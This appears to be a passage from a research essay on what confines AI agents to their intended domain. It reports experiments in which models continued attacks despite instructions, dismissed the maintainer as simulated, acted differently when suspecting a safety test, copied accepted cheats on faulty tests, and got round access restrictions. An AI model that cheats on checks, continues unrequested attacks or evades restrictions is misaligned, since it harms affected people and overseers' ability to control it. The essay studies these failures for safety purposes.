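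An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, although the model still continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The instruction was also in the summary, and it might have worked better in the user's own prompt.

The facts may have failed to stop the model because they played little part in its planning. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that continued an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. In his dialogue with Jeremy Gillen, Matt MacDermott imagined a system that never considers a useful option it knows about. In these runs, the models often didn't consider a reason to stop. When Mythos 5 discussed whether the maintainer was real, it often used bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

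Newer Claude models attempted attacks of this kind much less often. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted one in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in a safety test, which may explain part of the improvement.

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning usually included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real system. GPT-5.5 didn't go ahead mainly because of practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect limited ability rather than a good habit. A more capable model might get past the same obstacles.

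### Do the bounds depend only on context?

Even if an agent can plan in any domain and thinks of options from all of them, context is not the only thing that can confine it, because different agents behave differently in the same context. Vaid gave Claude Opus 5.5 examples of cheats that had been accepted, similar to those that nearly every copy of GPT-5.6 Luna had imitated. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The instructions and the tests were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

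This supports the view that a well-trained habit is part of the agent and can go with it into new contexts. An honest bookkeeper doesn't start stealing after moving to an office with no written rule against it. Similarly, a tax assistant with a strong habit of asking before taking on other work might keep asking even if the firm forgot to tell it to. Removing knowledge from a model also changes the agent itself, but a habit can confine the agent without removing any of its abilities.

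The main objection is that pressure to finish a task can override a habit. In one of Vaid's experiments, no agents cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks also favours reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, though they call their evidence relatively indirect. A good record in one setting also may not carry over to another. Vaid cites a different experiment in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

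Yet the drive to finish a task is probably a trained habit too. If so, the agent has two conflicting habits, and context affects which one it follows. In Vaid's teams, one cheater whose work had no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to two. In a similar experiment where the cheat had already been marked as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

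Habits can also confine an agent, so its bounds don't depend only on context. But how reliably habits confine it does depend on context, especially on whether the agent can finish its task without leaving the domain. To find out how strong a tax assistant's habit is, the firm would have to give it a goal it can't reach through tax work.

The firm can combine several bounds, but they may all fail at once. Suppose an instruction and a habit each fail in 1% of tasks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in only one task in 10,000. But if both fail in the same 1% of tasks, because the assistant can't finish those within tax, the second bound adds nothing, and over 10,000 tasks the firm would get about 100 campaigns it didn't ask for instead of the one it expected.

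The firm can limit what the assistant can reach, for example by giving it no access to the advertising account. Such restrictions don't depend on the assistant's inclinations, and Järviniemi and colleagues consider them essential for security tests. But people can set them up wrongly, as happened when Claude's supposed simulation was connected to the internet. An agent with general planning skill may also be good at finding a way around them.
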